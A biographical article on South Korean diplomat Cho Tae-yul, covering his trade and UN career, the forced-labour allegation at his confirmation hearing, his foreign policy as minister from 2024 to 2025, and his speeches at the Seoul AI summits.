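# Cho Tae-yul: career diplomat and South Korean foreign minister, 2024 to 2025

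## Education and diplomatic career, 1979 to 2019

Cho Tae-yul (조태열, born 1955; also spelled Cho Tae-yeol) is a South Korean career diplomat who was foreign minister from January 2024 to July 2025. During his term, Seoul hosted a summit on military AI in September 2024, and President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law three months later. Before becoming minister, Cho spent four decades in the foreign service, where he became known for his work on trade.

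### Education and first postings

Cho is the third son of the poet Cho Ji-hoon, according to KoreaWho's *Cho Tae-yul* (2024). He earned a law degree from Seoul National University in February 1979, passed the state examination for diplomats in May and joined South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) in July. The ministry's *Profile* gives these dates, as well as the month and year of each later post. Korean press reports tend to identify the ministry's officials by examination class, and The Asia Business Daily's *Foreign Minister Nominee Cho Tae-yeol... Trade Expert and Ideal Candidate* places Cho in the thirteenth.

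Cho continued studying after he joined the ministry. According to *Impact Player*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he studied public international law at Seoul National University's graduate school from 1979 to 1981 and international relations at Oxford from 1982. The Oxford course was the Foreign Service Programme, a year of training for diplomats, which he completed in June 1983. KoreaWho also lists a full master's programme in Seoul, but the ministry lists only his law degree and the Oxford course.

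His first posting abroad was as second secretary in Thailand, in July 1984. He went to the embassy in Washington as first secretary in January 1990 and to Saudi Arabia as counsellor in November 1992. He then returned to Seoul and spent a year as assistant to the foreign minister. In February 1995, a few weeks after the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in Geneva, he took over one of the ministry's international trade divisions. He worked at South Korea's mission in Geneva from June 1996, then returned to Washington as a counsellor in January 2000.

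### Trade diplomacy, 2002 to 2008

From 1998 to 2013, South Korea ran its trade policy from the foreign ministry, which was then called the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MOFAT) and included the trade minister. OECD's *Hyun Chong KIM* lists Kim Hyun-chong as trade minister at MOFAT from 2004 to 2007 and again in 2017, after the post had moved to the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy.

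A diplomat in Cho's line of work therefore did much of what a commerce ministry does elsewhere. He negotiated tariffs and standards, answered foreign governments' complaints about Korean rules, and argued his country's position at the WTO. The work also required people from outside the diplomatic service. When MOFAT opened a bureau for free trade agreements in early 2006, to run talks with some twenty countries at once, only 8 of the bureau's 32 staff came from the ministry. The others came from other ministries, companies, research institutes and law practice, and nine of the 32 were licensed to practise law, as 월간 인삼·약초 (2006), a Korean monthly on ginseng and medicinal herbs, reported from a visit to the office.

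Cho returned to trade work at the ministry in July 2002 as deputy director-general for trade policy planning. In January 2003 he joined President-elect Roh Moo-hyun's transition committee as a special commissioner, and in April he became Director-General of the Bilateral Trade Bureau.

The United States was the most demanding of the bureau's partners. *South Korea-U.S. Economic Relations* (Manyin, 2004), a survey for the US Congress, reports that South Korea was then America's seventh-largest trading partner and sixth-largest export market, and that American companies had invested nearly $20 billion there in seven years. The two governments had held quarterly working-level trade meetings since early 2001, when Cho was at the Washington embassy, and their disputes were less bitter than in the 1980s and 1990s.

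One of those disputes ended while Cho was at the bureau. The Korean government had sponsored a common software platform for mobile internet services, called WIPI, and planned to require the country's phone networks to use it. American suppliers stood to lose the market. The two sides settled in April 2004, and the Office of the US Trade Representative announced that American firms now had unimpeded access. Its head, Robert Zoellick, objected to countries that "mandate exclusive standards that have the effect of shutting us out". The dispute was a bilateral trade matter, but Cho's role in settling it is not known.

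By June 2005, Cho had left for Geneva with two other disputes still unresolved. South Korea had banned American beef in 2003 after a case of mad cow disease, and its "screen quotas" limited the dates and screen time open to foreign films. Seoul and Washington began to consider a free trade agreement in early 2005, but American officials told South Korea that June that it was too early to start negotiations with such issues unsettled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

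### Geneva and the hormones case

Cho served in Geneva from January 2005, but his biographies disagree about his title there. CSIS and The Washington Diplomat's *His Excellency Cho Tae-yul* call him Permanent Representative, the head of the mission. The Asan Institute's *Participant Biographies*, which the Seoul think tank published when Cho spoke there as minister, and KoreaWho call him Deputy Permanent Representative. The ministry's wording, "Ambassador, Korean Permanent Mission", which World Policy Conference's *Cho Tae-yul* repeats, fits either title, because a large mission can have more than one diplomat with the rank of ambassador. Deputy is very probably right. The Asan biography calls him Permanent Representative in New York but Deputy Permanent Representative in Geneva, so the distinction was deliberate, while "Ambassador, Permanent Mission" is easily misread as the higher rank.

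Asan's biography also credits him with a key role as South Korea's representative in the Doha round, the WTO's long and unsuccessful attempt to reach a new global trade deal, but gives no details. His two chairmanships at the WTO are better documented.

The better-known post was chair of the panel in *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*. In a commentary on the case, METI (2008), Japan's trade ministry names Tae-Yul Cho as chairperson and William Ehlers and Claudia Orozco as the other panellists. The European Communities (EC), forerunner of the European Union, had earlier lost a WTO case over their ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. When a government loses such a case and does not comply, the WTO can let the winner "suspend obligations", which in practice means charging punitive tariffs, as the United States and Canada did. The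 EC then changed their rules, declared that they now complied, and in November 2004 opened a new case arguing that the American retaliation should have stopped, according to USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*. They brought a parallel case against Canada.

The panel had to deal with a gap in the rules. Retaliation is lawful only until the offending measure is removed, but the rules did not settle who must bring a case when the losing side says it has removed the measure and the winning side disagrees. The EC argued that the United States and Canada should have brought one, through the WTO's procedure for testing compliance, if they wanted to keep their tariffs. The panel did not accept this, and the EC appealed on that point.

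Before it reached any of that, the panel agreed on 1 August 2005 to open its hearings to the public. WTO panels ordinarily met in private, but the parties had jointly asked for open hearings in June. In its letter, reprinted in the WTO's *Report of the Panel* (2017), the panel based the decision on that request and on its duty to keep its procedures objective and impartial.

Cho's panel took its final form on 6 June 2005 and issued an interim report on 31 July 2007, and its final report went to WTO members on 31 March 2008. In October 2008 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, upheld the panel's central finding that the EC had not proved unlawful retaliation, because it had not proved that the offending measure was gone. It reversed the panel on other matters. InforMEA's *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008) summarises the ruling.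 When members adopted the reports on 14 November, the EC called the appeal ruling one of the most important so far and praised one of the reversals in particular, according to the WTO (2008).

The Asan biography dates Cho's chairmanship of the WTO panel to 2005–2007, which slightly understates its length. The panel was still working when he returned to South Korea for a senior trade post in December 2006. By then, South Korea was in its own argument with Washington over beef. WTO panellists serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments.

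Cho also chaired the Committee on Government Procurement, which oversees an agreement under which some WTO members open their public contracts to one another's companies. Two Taiwanese officials attended a WTO seminar on the agreement in Geneva in June 2005, and their report, *參加世界貿易組織 WTO 政府採購協定 GPA 研討會報告* (葉 and 許, 2005), lists Ambassador Tae-yul Cho of Korea as the committee's chair and one of the opening speakers. Nine governments, including Taiwan's, were applying to join the agreement at the time, and five more, including China's, had promised to. According to the Asan biography, Cho chaired the committee until 2007.

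### Deputy Minister for Trade

Cho became Deputy Minister for Trade in December 2006, during the largest negotiation MOFAT had undertaken. South Korea and the United States had announced talks on a free trade agreement on 2 February 2006. They faced a deadline of 1 July 2007, when the US president's authority to submit a trade deal to Congress under a fast-track procedure expired (US-Korea Institute at SAIS, 2010). The negotiators reached a deal in April 2007, and the governments signed it that summer. Experts thought it could add about $20 billion a year to bilateral trade worth $78 billion.

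Kim Jong-hoon, not Cho, was the agreement's chief negotiator. Kim had run the Bilateral Trade Bureau before Cho, as World Economic Forum's *Kim Jong-Hoon* shows. Kim's deputy in the talks was Lee Hye-min. The Cattle Site's *Full Beef Imports Prerequisite for FTA Approval by Congress* (2007) calls Lee "Deputy Trade Minister" in July 2007, when Cho held a post of almost the same name, so a press report from that year that quotes a deputy trade minister may well mean Lee. Cho was a senior trade official in the ministry for the last four months of the negotiations and the year of debate that followed, but there is no detailed record of what he did in that time.

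That argument was again about beef. South Korea, once the third-largest foreign market for American beef at about $850 million a year, had reopened only to boneless meat from younger cattle. Reuters (2007) reported that the chief American negotiator, Wendy Cutler, told business executives in October 2007 that Congress would not consider the agreement until Korea opened its beef market further. Reuters' *South Korea sees U.S. trade deal approval by February* (2007) reported that Kim Jong-hoon, by then trade minister, still expected the Korean parliament to approve the agreement by February 2008, but warned that American pressure on beef and cars could cause a backlash. Neither legislature had ratified it when Cho left for Madrid in May.

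### Spain, development aid and Gyeonggi Province

He was ambassador to Spain from May 2008 to 2011, and in March 2012 Spain awarded him the Grand Cross of its Order of Civil Merit. In June 2011 he became MOFAT's Ambassador for Development Cooperation, a post that also put him on the advisory group of the UN Development Cooperation Forum, where donor and recipient governments discuss aid. South Korea had depended on foreign aid after the Korean War, and Cho later returned to that history in his work at the UN.

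In April 2012 he began an eleven-month secondment to Gyeonggi, the province that surrounds Seoul, as its Ambassador for International Relations. Such secondments give a provincial government an experienced diplomat to help with its dealings abroad.

### Second Vice Minister, 2013 to 2016

Since 2005 the foreign ministry has had two vice ministers. The first handles relations with individual countries, and the second handles multilateral diplomacy, which covers the UN, other international organisations and development aid. President Park Geun-hye's new government appointed Cho, a trade specialist, as Second Vice Minister on 13 March 2013, just as the ministry lost responsibility for trade and went back to its older name.

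He held the office for three years and eight months, until 17 November 2016, longer than anyone else has. For about twenty of those months the First Vice Minister was Cho Tae-yong, a diplomat who later headed the intelligence service, and their similar names make accounts of the period easy to misread. Cho Tae-yul also sat on the World Economic Forum's Global Agenda Council on the Arctic, an expert group, from 2014 to 2016. The later allegation against him concerns his part, during these years, in the forced-labour cases, lawsuits in Korean courts by people made to work for Japanese companies under colonial rule.

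### Ambassador to the United Nations, 2016 to 2019

Cho presented his credentials in New York on 5 December 2016 to Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General and a former South Korean vice minister. On 25 January 2017 the Peacebuilding Commission, an advisory body of UN member states that tries to keep countries from sliding back into war, elected South Korea by acclamation, and Cho became its chair. The UN Peacebuilding Commission's *Summary record* (2017) sets out his programme. He wanted closer work with the Security Council and the other main UN bodies, more partners outside the UN, steadier funding for peacebuilding, a larger role for women and young people, and more efficient working methods. He also pointed to South Korea's own rise from extreme poverty and weak institutions after its war to a strong economy and a democracy, and argued that peace came from hard decisions and compromise.

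El Salvador's ambassador immediately objected that the Commission worked almost wholly for Africa. He said that half of the 44 activities in the proposed workplan concerned particular countries, and that regions such as his own had experience that nobody asked them to share. Cho answered that he was planning an event in Asia. That event, a peacebuilding conference, took place in Seoul that November, organised by South Korea with the UN's peacebuilding office and the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation. The programme still centred on Africa. Cho told journalists that regional organisations were "better poised to understand the root causes" of conflicts and that he favoured stronger regional cooperation, especially in Africa, as UN News' *Enhancing regional partnerships among top priorities for UN Peacebuilding Commission in 2017* reported.

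In June, Cho reported to the Security Council on the Peacebuilding Commission's work, as described in the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, Chair of Peacebuilding Commission Underlines New Focus* (2017). He had convened a meeting on the Sahel in March and travelled to Chad for a ministerial meeting on the region. The Commission had also discussed the Gambia, which was going through a fragile change of government, and the Solomon Islands, which an international assistance mission was about to leave.

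Cho gave a fuller account when he handed over to Romania's ambassador, Ion Jinga, in January 2018. In the UN Peacebuilding Commission's *Remarks by the Chair of the PBC* (2018), he said the year's results included an agreement with the World Bank to meet every year about the countries on the Commission's list, a visit to the African Union, and the Commission's help in keeping attention on the Gambia after the Security Council had stopped discussing it. This is Cho's account of his own year, and it mostly describes meetings. He was fairly frank about that, saying it was critical that these engagements "do not end with one-off meetings" and calling practical help to the countries the Commission's greatest task. The agreement with the World Bank is the most solid result, since the Bank has money and the Commission has almost none of its own. The United Nations reported that South Korea stayed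 on as a vice-chair for 2018.

Cho spent the other half of his first year on North Korea. South Korea had no seat on the Security Council in 2017, so he spoke there by invitation and had no vote. After North Korea tested long-range missiles in July, the Council passed resolution 2371 on 5 August, banning North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and lead (United Nations, *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Democratic People’s Republic of Korea*, 2017). Japan estimated that the ban would cost North Korea about $1 billion. Cho spoke at the 5 August meeting and later signed and sent the Council's sanctions committee his government's report on how it was carrying out the resolution (Cho, 2017).

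A nuclear test followed at the start of September. On 11 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2375, which targeted two more sources of income, textile exports and workers sent abroad, and limited oil supplies for the first time. It capped refined petroleum at 2 million barrels a year from 2018 and crude oil at the amount supplied over the previous twelve months.

Cho's speech that evening, reported in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017), is the clearest statement of his position on sanctions from these years. He said the aim was "not to bring [that country] to its knees, but to achieve a peaceful solution". He argued that because North Korea was refusing to talk to anyone, heavier sanctions were the only diplomatic means left to bring it back to negotiations, and that they would seriously weaken its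 ability to develop more nuclear weapons if states carried them out in full. He warned that the alternative for North Korea was deeper isolation, which would endanger its political stability and economy.

Other countries voted for the same text but drew different conclusions from it. China and Russia wanted the Council to take up their joint plan for talks, and hoped for assurances that the United States was not seeking to topple the North Korean government or send troops across the 38th parallel. China also demanded the removal of THAAD, the American missile-defence system in South Korea. Sweden had told the Council in August that "sanctions alone will never solve this situation" (UN Security Council, 2017), and pressed for new channels of communication between the two Koreas. Cho did not dispute that talks were the goal, but he argued that pressure had to come first and that it would work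 only if every state enforced the measures. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, attached the same condition.

Cho's last major role in New York was president of the executive board that supervises the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) and the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS). Member states elected him in December 2018, making him the first South Korean to hold the post since the board was created in 1994. He chaired the board through 2019, with regular sessions in January and September and the annual meeting in June. *South Korean diplomat to lead UN development agencies* (The Korea Times, 2018) reported that the foreign ministry expected him to act as a bridge between traditional donors and recipients because South Korea had been both.

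Cho retired in December 2019. The South Korean government had awarded him the Order of Service Merit with red stripes in February 2008, at the end of his time as Deputy Minister for Trade, and it awarded him the next grade, with yellow stripes, in June 2020. He published a memoir, *The Power of Pride and Principle*, in 2021.

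## Appointment as foreign minister and the dispute over values in diplomacy

### Nomination and confirmation

Cho had been out of government for four years when President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, nominated him as foreign minister on 19 December 2023. The sitting minister, Park Jin, wanted to run for parliament the following April. Yoon's chief of staff, Kim Dae-ki, said Cho's knowledge of trade would help now that economics and security had become hard to separate. *Eyeing economic security, President Yoon names NIS, foreign minister picks* (Son, 2023) reported that the president's office also announced a new bureau for economic security that day. CSIS expected Cho's background to matter in Asia-Pacific trade talks on the American-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework and on the CPTPP, a trade pact South Korea had not joined.

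The National Assembly's foreign affairs committee questioned Cho on 8 January 2024 and adopted its report the next day. The committee found him qualified but noted his suspected involvement in a court scandal from Park Geun-hye's presidency. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the hearing was widely seen as a formality, because the prime minister is the only cabinet member whose appointment needs parliament's approval. The Assembly only gives an opinion on other ministers, so the opposition Democratic Party could not block Cho even though it held most of the seats.

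Yoon appointed Cho on 10 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Appoints Cho Tae-yeol as New Foreign Minister*, and Wikipedia dates his term from that day. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Former Ministers* ends Park Jin's term on 10 January but begins Cho's on 12 January. It doesn't explain the gap, but the ministry probably counts from the day Cho took up his duties.

### The forced-labour allegation

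The angriest exchanges at the hearing were about Cho's years as Second Vice Minister. The Supreme Court had ruled in favour of forced-labour claimants in 2012 but did not issue a final judgment until October 2018. Prosecutors came to believe that Yang Sung-tae, chief justice from 2011 to 2017, had delayed the litigation to please President Park, whose support he wanted for a new appellate court.

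Cho allegedly met Lim Jong-heon, then deputy head of the National Court Administration, in 2015 to discuss delaying the cases. The foreign ministry allegedly then sent the Supreme Court a written opinion for that purpose. Prosecutors mentioned the meeting in the indictment but did not charge Cho, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nomination Hearing for Cho Tae-yeol, Minister of Foreign Affairs*. Yoon, who later nominated Cho, headed the Seoul Central District Prosecutors' Office when it conducted the investigation, as The Asia Business Daily noted in a report on the later trials.

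Lee Yong-seon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, argued that it was collusion if the ministry had received a "model answer" from the court and sent it back as its own opinion to overturn the earlier ruling. His colleague Kim Hong-gul said elderly claimants had died waiting, and he blamed Cho, Lim and Yoo Myung-hwan. Yoo, a former foreign minister, had become an adviser to Kim & Chang, the law firm acting for the Japanese companies. Cho acknowledged meeting Yoo in November 2015. He said they occasionally had lunch because Yoo had been his superior, but that he had "deliberately avoided this issue".

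Cho did not deny that the ministry and the court administration had discussed the matter, but said they had done so in the national interest. He expressed sorrow for the victims and rejected the charge of judicial misconduct. Jeong Jin-seok of the ruling People Power Party defended him, saying that courts in the United States and Britain customarily seek and respect the foreign ministry's opinion when a case has diplomatic consequences. Jeong argued that the judiciary was part of the state and that the state should speak with one voice.

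Jeong's argument justifies a ministry in filing an opinion, but it does not answer Lee's objection that court officials had privately helped to prepare this one. Even if claimants can respond to the filed opinion, they have no way to respond to a private understanding they don't know about. The dispute therefore depended on what the ministry and Lim's office had communicated to each other, which a one-day hearing could not establish.

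Four weeks later, on 5 February 2024, the Seoul Central District Court gave Lim a suspended two-year prison sentence. It convicted him of, among other things, effectively drafting court papers for the labour ministry in a case about a teachers' union and devising a defence strategy for a lawmaker on trial. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Sentences Former Deputy Chief of Judicial Administration Im Jong-heon*, the court acquitted him on the counts closest to the allegation against Cho: reviewing the course of the forced-labour cases from the Japanese companies' side, and receiving and approving the foreign ministry's opinion in advance. The Seoul High Court imposed the same sentence on 27 November 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Im Jongheon, Former Deputy Director of National Court Administration, Receives Suspended Sentence* does not cover the individual counts, but the unchanged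 sentence makes a new conviction over forced labour unlikely.

A court acquitted Yang of all charges in January 2024, a few weeks after Cho's hearing. On 30 January 2026 the High Court convicted him on two counts, one concerning a dispute over teachers' pensions and the other a lawsuit by former lawmakers of a dissolved left-wing party. It gave him a suspended sentence of six months. It upheld his acquittal on the other 45 charges, including the forced-labour allegations, as The Star's *Former South Korean chief justice gets suspended prison term* (2026) reported. Yang and the prosecutors both appealed to the Supreme Court in February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Chief Justice Yang Sung-tae Appeals 'Judicial Farming' Scandal Case* and *First-instance acquittal overturned, partial guilty verdict on appeal*.

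These verdicts help Cho, since judges heard the charge that most resembled Lee's accusation and did not convict. They do not settle whether his contacts with Lim were proper, because Cho himself was never tried and abuse of authority is a narrow offence. The first court acquitted Yang partly because a chief justice has no power to intervene in other judges' cases and so, in its view, could not abuse it. The High Court partly rejected that reasoning, holding that a request which looks like routine administration can be a crime if it interferes in a trial (The Asia Business Daily's *"Judicial Corruption" Yang Sungtae Convicted on Appeal*).

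### Values and interests

Cho took over a foreign policy that Yoon's government had built around the American alliance, reconciliation with Japan and the slogan "Global Pivotal State", which meant a larger role for South Korea in world affairs. He did not propose to change it, arguing in his *Inauguration Speech* (2024) that the government had little choice. He said that liberal and authoritarian states were drawing apart, and that security, economics and technology had become so closely connected that no country could separate economic diplomacy from security. This made it "structurally difficult" to pursue practical interests while neglecting values.

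He had made the same case at his hearing. Daum's *China trust needed but priority remains on US* (2024) reports that he called values-based diplomacy "inevitable" there and said that the national interests of countries with shared democratic values would align. This is mainly an argument about interests. A government with no particular attachment to democracy could accept it if it agreed that the world was dividing into blocs and that South Korea's suppliers, customers and protectors were mostly in one of them.

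In the speech, Cho turned this into instructions for the ministry. A former trade negotiator, he complained that it had long favoured political work over economic work and kept the two in separate bureaus, which led to poor decisions. He wanted the political and economic staff to work out policy together before it reached him, and he promised incentives for diplomats who had served on both sides.

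He also wanted South Korea to become a strong candidate for a "G7 plus", an enlarged version of the group of seven rich democracies. He described the country's seat on the UN Security Council for 2024 and 2025 as a test of whether it would supply the people and money that such a role required. Finally, he said that diplomacy should serve ordinary citizens. This included protection from North Korea's nuclear weapons, safe travel, help for companies abroad and opportunities for young people. He recalled that as a new vice minister he had gone to see the head of an association of start-up companies.

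Cho defended the policy most fully on 7 January 2025, a month after Yoon's declaration of martial law, in his *Korean Council on Foreign Relations New Year's Address* (2025) to an audience of retired diplomats. He rejected the claim that too much attention to values had misdirected foreign policy. He said that treating values and national interests as opposites "strays from reality" when authoritarian states are challenging democratic ones. He argued that South Korea had prospered under a rules-based international order and so had a practical reason to help other democracies defend it. He added that it would be contradictory to abandon abroad the democratic values that Koreans had worked hard to uphold at home.

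He did not name the critics he was answering. A month earlier, opposition parties led by the Democratic Party had made the charge in their first impeachment motion against Yoon. They focused mainly on martial law, but also accused him of antagonising North Korea, China and Russia in the name of values-based diplomacy. They dropped that passage from their second motion.

### China

Cho's own remarks supported some of the critics' case. The day after his nomination, he told reporters that relations with China were "as important as our alliance with the United States". He compared South Korean diplomacy to a pendulum that swings between China on one side and the United States and Japan on the other, and conceded that it "might have swung too much" away from Beijing when Yoon took office. He defended this as a correction, saying the previous government had been "somewhat careless" with Washington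 and Tokyo, according to Daum's *Newly nominated foreign minister pledges to improve ties with China*.

At the hearing less than three weeks later, Cho was more guarded. He told lawmakers that South Korea should deal with China without undermining its alliance with the United States, and that a perfect balance between the two was impossible. "An alliance is an alliance and a partner is a partner", he said. He would try to build trust with Beijing but would not hurry to expand the relationship.

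Cho later cited the May 2024 summit of South Korea, Japan and China in Seoul as evidence that this had worked. It was the first in four and a half years, and the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, attended. In the January 2025 address, Cho also cited three official meetings with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and a summit between the South Korean and Chinese presidents in Peru in November 2024. He asked whether these achievements "count for nothing".

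Yoon's government deserves some credit for resuming the three-way summits, which had stopped before he became president in May 2022. A summit is weaker evidence about the state of relations, however, and Cho's own statement that they improved during his term implies that they had needed repair. Disagreements also remained. In April 2025 Cho told the Asan Plenum, a conference in Seoul, that he had recently argued with Wang about the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. In the same speech, *Congratulatory Remarks* (2025), he said that resumed dialogue and cooperation had vindicated the government's "principled approach".

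### Russia and North Korea

At his hearing, Cho had promised to keep relations with Russia stable despite the war in Ukraine. But in June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a treaty on a comprehensive strategic partnership, and North Korea later sent troops to fight for Russia. Some critics blamed South Korea's handling of both countries. Cho replied in January 2025 that the two governments were cooperating because the war had made them need each other, not because of South Korean policy.

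The timing supports Cho on the main point. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before Yoon took office, and a long war gave Moscow reasons to want North Korean help whatever Seoul did. The timing does not answer the milder criticism that South Korea might have had more influence over what North Korea received in return if it had been on better terms with Moscow. Cho seems to have accepted that such influence was worth having, since he ruled out business as usual but kept talking to Russia, which he called a key player in the future of the Korean peninsula.

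On North Korea, Cho kept to the view he had argued at the UN in 2017, that outside pressure should bring it to negotiate. In his opening statement at the hearing, he said the task was to make the North realise that giving up its nuclear weapons through dialogue was "the only way to survive", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cho Tae-yeol*. He also promised to keep raising the North's human rights record at the UN.

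Donald Trump's return to office brought a different worry, that Washington might negotiate directly with North Korea and settle for a deal that protected only the United States. Cho wanted Seoul and Washington to agree before any talks that complete denuclearisation was still the goal. In April 2025 he said the North must not keep the means to destroy the South with nuclear weapons, even if it gave up the missiles that could cross the Pacific.

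### The United States

Preparing for Trump also tested Cho's claim that democracies' interests were converging. By January 2025 he was warning that a "transactional approach" to international relations was putting alliances in doubt. His response was mostly commercial. After the American election he met the finance and trade ministers every Monday, and the government prepared offers of economic cooperation, especially in shipbuilding, which Trump had raised with Yoon. Cho acknowledged that the government had trouble reaching Trump and his close advisers directly, but said that other countries had the same difficulty and that the alliance had not suffered.

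By April he could point to two three-way meetings with the new US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and Japan's foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, and to renewed American promises to defend South Korea. His review that month did not mention that, during the same period, the US Department of Energy had put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries, whose researchers face extra checks before they can work with the department's laboratories. The listing was embarrassing for a minister who had made close cooperation with Washington on technology a central part of his policy, though it did not undo the alliance.

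### Japan

Cho said in April 2025 that no relationship had progressed more over the previous three years than the one with Japan, citing 14 summits and 14 foreign ministers' meetings. He considered good relations with Tokyo a condition for three-way cooperation with Washington, and compared the two to interlocking cogwheels.

The forced-labour cases were the hardest part of that relationship, and Cho now had to deal with them as minister. In March 2023 Yoon's government had announced that a Korean foundation would compensate successful claimants so that the Japanese companies would not have to pay. The money was to come from voluntary donations by Korean companies that had benefited from the funds Japan gave South Korea under their 1965 treaty, which Japan considered to have settled the matter. Some claimants accepted, but others did not, and Korean courts rejected the government's applications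 to pay them through the scheme. Cho kept it anyway, telling the hearing there was no other way forward. A ruling-party lawmaker, Tae Young-ho, warned that further court victories for claimants would increase the demand for compensation and urged him to seek a political solution between the two countries' leaders.

The dispute over the Sado mine put the approach under more strain. Japan had used Koreans as forced labour at the mine during the colonial period and wanted UNESCO to make it a World Heritage site. South Korea could have opposed the listing but agreed to it in July 2024, on condition that Japan first install an exhibition about the Korean workers and hold a memorial for them every year. When it emerged that the exhibition's panels did not use the word "forced", critics accused the government of "humiliating diplomacy".

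Cho called this criticism unfair in parliament that August. He said he had refused to accept less than South Korea obtained in 2015, when Japan sought the listing of Hashima, another site of forced labour, and that his negotiators had not given up on the question of coercion. He argued that Japan had taken concrete steps this time, and that blocking the listing might have satisfied public anger but would have gained nothing, as The Asia Business Daily's *Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yeol Calls Japan's Sado Mine 'Humiliating Diplomacy' Criticism "Unfair"* reported.

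His defence depended on Japan keeping its commitments, and the first memorial went badly. South Korea withdrew the day before the ceremony in November 2024, in a dispute over the arrangements, and held a separate one. Cho had exchanged a veto that he could use only once for commitments that needed Japanese goodwill every year. Relations survived, which was much of what he wanted, but the critics had a fair point about what he had given up. The following April, Cho said that "it takes two to tango" and asked both countries to reflect on what had gone wrong.

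### Cuba, Syria and the G7

Cho's government was willing to deal with states that did not share its values. South Korea established diplomatic relations with Cuba, a communist state, in February 2024 and with Syria in April 2025. Both countries had long been closer to North Korea. Cho oversaw both agreements and was plainly proud of them. They do not fit a policy of preferring democracies, but they are consistent with his claim that values and interests need not conflict.

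He made less progress towards the "G7 plus". After attending a G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Italy in autumn 2024, he said that the group and South Korea should "think seriously about next steps", but South Korea did not become a member. Cooperation with Europe was more concrete. South Korea signed a security and defence partnership with the European Union in November 2024, and by April 2025 NATO had invited it to four consecutive foreign ministers' meetings. Cho also cited two AI summits that Seoul hosted in 2024 as part of the country's efforts to shape new international rules.

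### Cho Hyun's "pragmatic diplomacy"

Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung of the Democratic Party, chose Cho Hyun, whose career closely resembled Cho Tae-yul's, as foreign minister. Cho Hyun took office on 19 July 2025. The Asia Business Daily reported that the two men had passed the same diplomatic examination and entered the ministry in the same year. Cho Hyun had also been Second Vice Minister and had succeeded Cho Tae-yul as ambassador to the UN.

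That October he set out the new government's policy in *Navigating a Turbulent World* (2025). He too described an international order that was breaking down, but he argued that South Korea should "set ideology aside" and decide each question by its national interest, because nobody could yet know what would replace that order. As a warning, he cited nineteenth-century Korea, where pragmatic scholars lost their influence and the kingdom fell into doctrinal disputes and eventually lost its sovereignty.

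Much of the policy stayed the same under Cho Hyun, who also wanted a strong American alliance, close work with Japan, more contact with like-minded countries and open channels to Russia. He promised a firm response to structures China had installed in the Yellow Sea. Both ministers asked for bipartisan support in almost the same terms.

Cho Tae-yul and Cho Hyun disagreed about the division between North Korea, China and Russia on one side and South Korea, the United States and Japan on the other. Cho Tae-yul had said in December 2023 that confrontation between the two blocs was "never good for South Korea", but as minister he mostly treated the division as a fact the country had to adapt to. Cho Hyun thought South Korean policy could make it better or worse, so he wanted to revive talks on a free trade agreement with China and Japan. He also wanted South Korea to learn to coexist with a powerful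 China, which bought about a fifth of its exports.

He kept North Korea's denuclearisation as the final goal but proposed first suspending the nuclear programme, then reducing it and finally dismantling it, while building a peace settlement. He was also less concerned than his predecessor about whether Washington or Seoul talked to Pyongyang first. His predecessor had spent his last months in office trying to make sure that the Americans did not go ahead without South Korea.

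## Positions on AI and its military use

The two Seoul AI summits that Cho cited took place in 2024. The May summit dealt mainly with civilian AI, and the September summit, which he hosted, dealt with military AI. Almost all his known statements about AI come from official speeches at these events, and ministry staff probably helped write those speeches. He does not appear to have given an interview or published an article on the subject, so the speeches are better evidence of his government's position than of his own.

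Cho came closest to stating a personal view on 13 March 2024, two months after he took office, when he introduced a lecture for ministry staff by Ha Jung-woo, an AI executive at the Korean internet company Naver. Cho compared AI's effect on society to that of the Industrial Revolution. Citing a book by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, he said AI would change the world order as nuclear weapons once had, according to The Korea Times' *FM Cho stresses need for new approach in diplomacy in AI era* (2024). He also told the diplomats to study other governments' AI policies and to help Korean AI companies expand abroad, as The Asia Business Daily's *Cho Tae-yeol "AI, a transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution"* reported.

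### The AI Global Forum

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, following a meeting at Bletchley Park in England. On 22 May Cho opened the AI Global Forum, which ran alongside the summit and included speakers from outside government.

In his *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum* (2024), he argued that separate efforts to govern AI risked producing "a patchwork of regulations", which would make it harder for companies to comply and leave people less sure how the law protected their civil rights. He wanted governments to coordinate so that their rules would work together. Similar arguments have come up in trade disputes, such as the one over South Korea's mobile software platform.

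Cho named innovation, safety and inclusivity as common priorities, in line with the official language of the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI, which governments adopted at the summit that week. He did not say which priority should give way when they conflict. He said South Korea, which makes both AI software and the hardware it runs on, had a particular role in shaping rules that respect human rights, the rule of law and freedom of speech.

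It was awkward for Cho to warn about too many initiatives while opening a new forum and announcing another for September. He listed South Korea's work in the OECD, the G20, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence and the UN, but did not say which of these bodies should do the coordinating.

### The Seoul summit on military AI

The September meeting was the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). South Korea and the Netherlands had held the first in The Hague in February 2023, before Cho was minister. At that summit, his predecessor, Park Jin, called for responsible military use of AI, and South Korea had already agreed to host the next one, according to Kang (2023), in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*.

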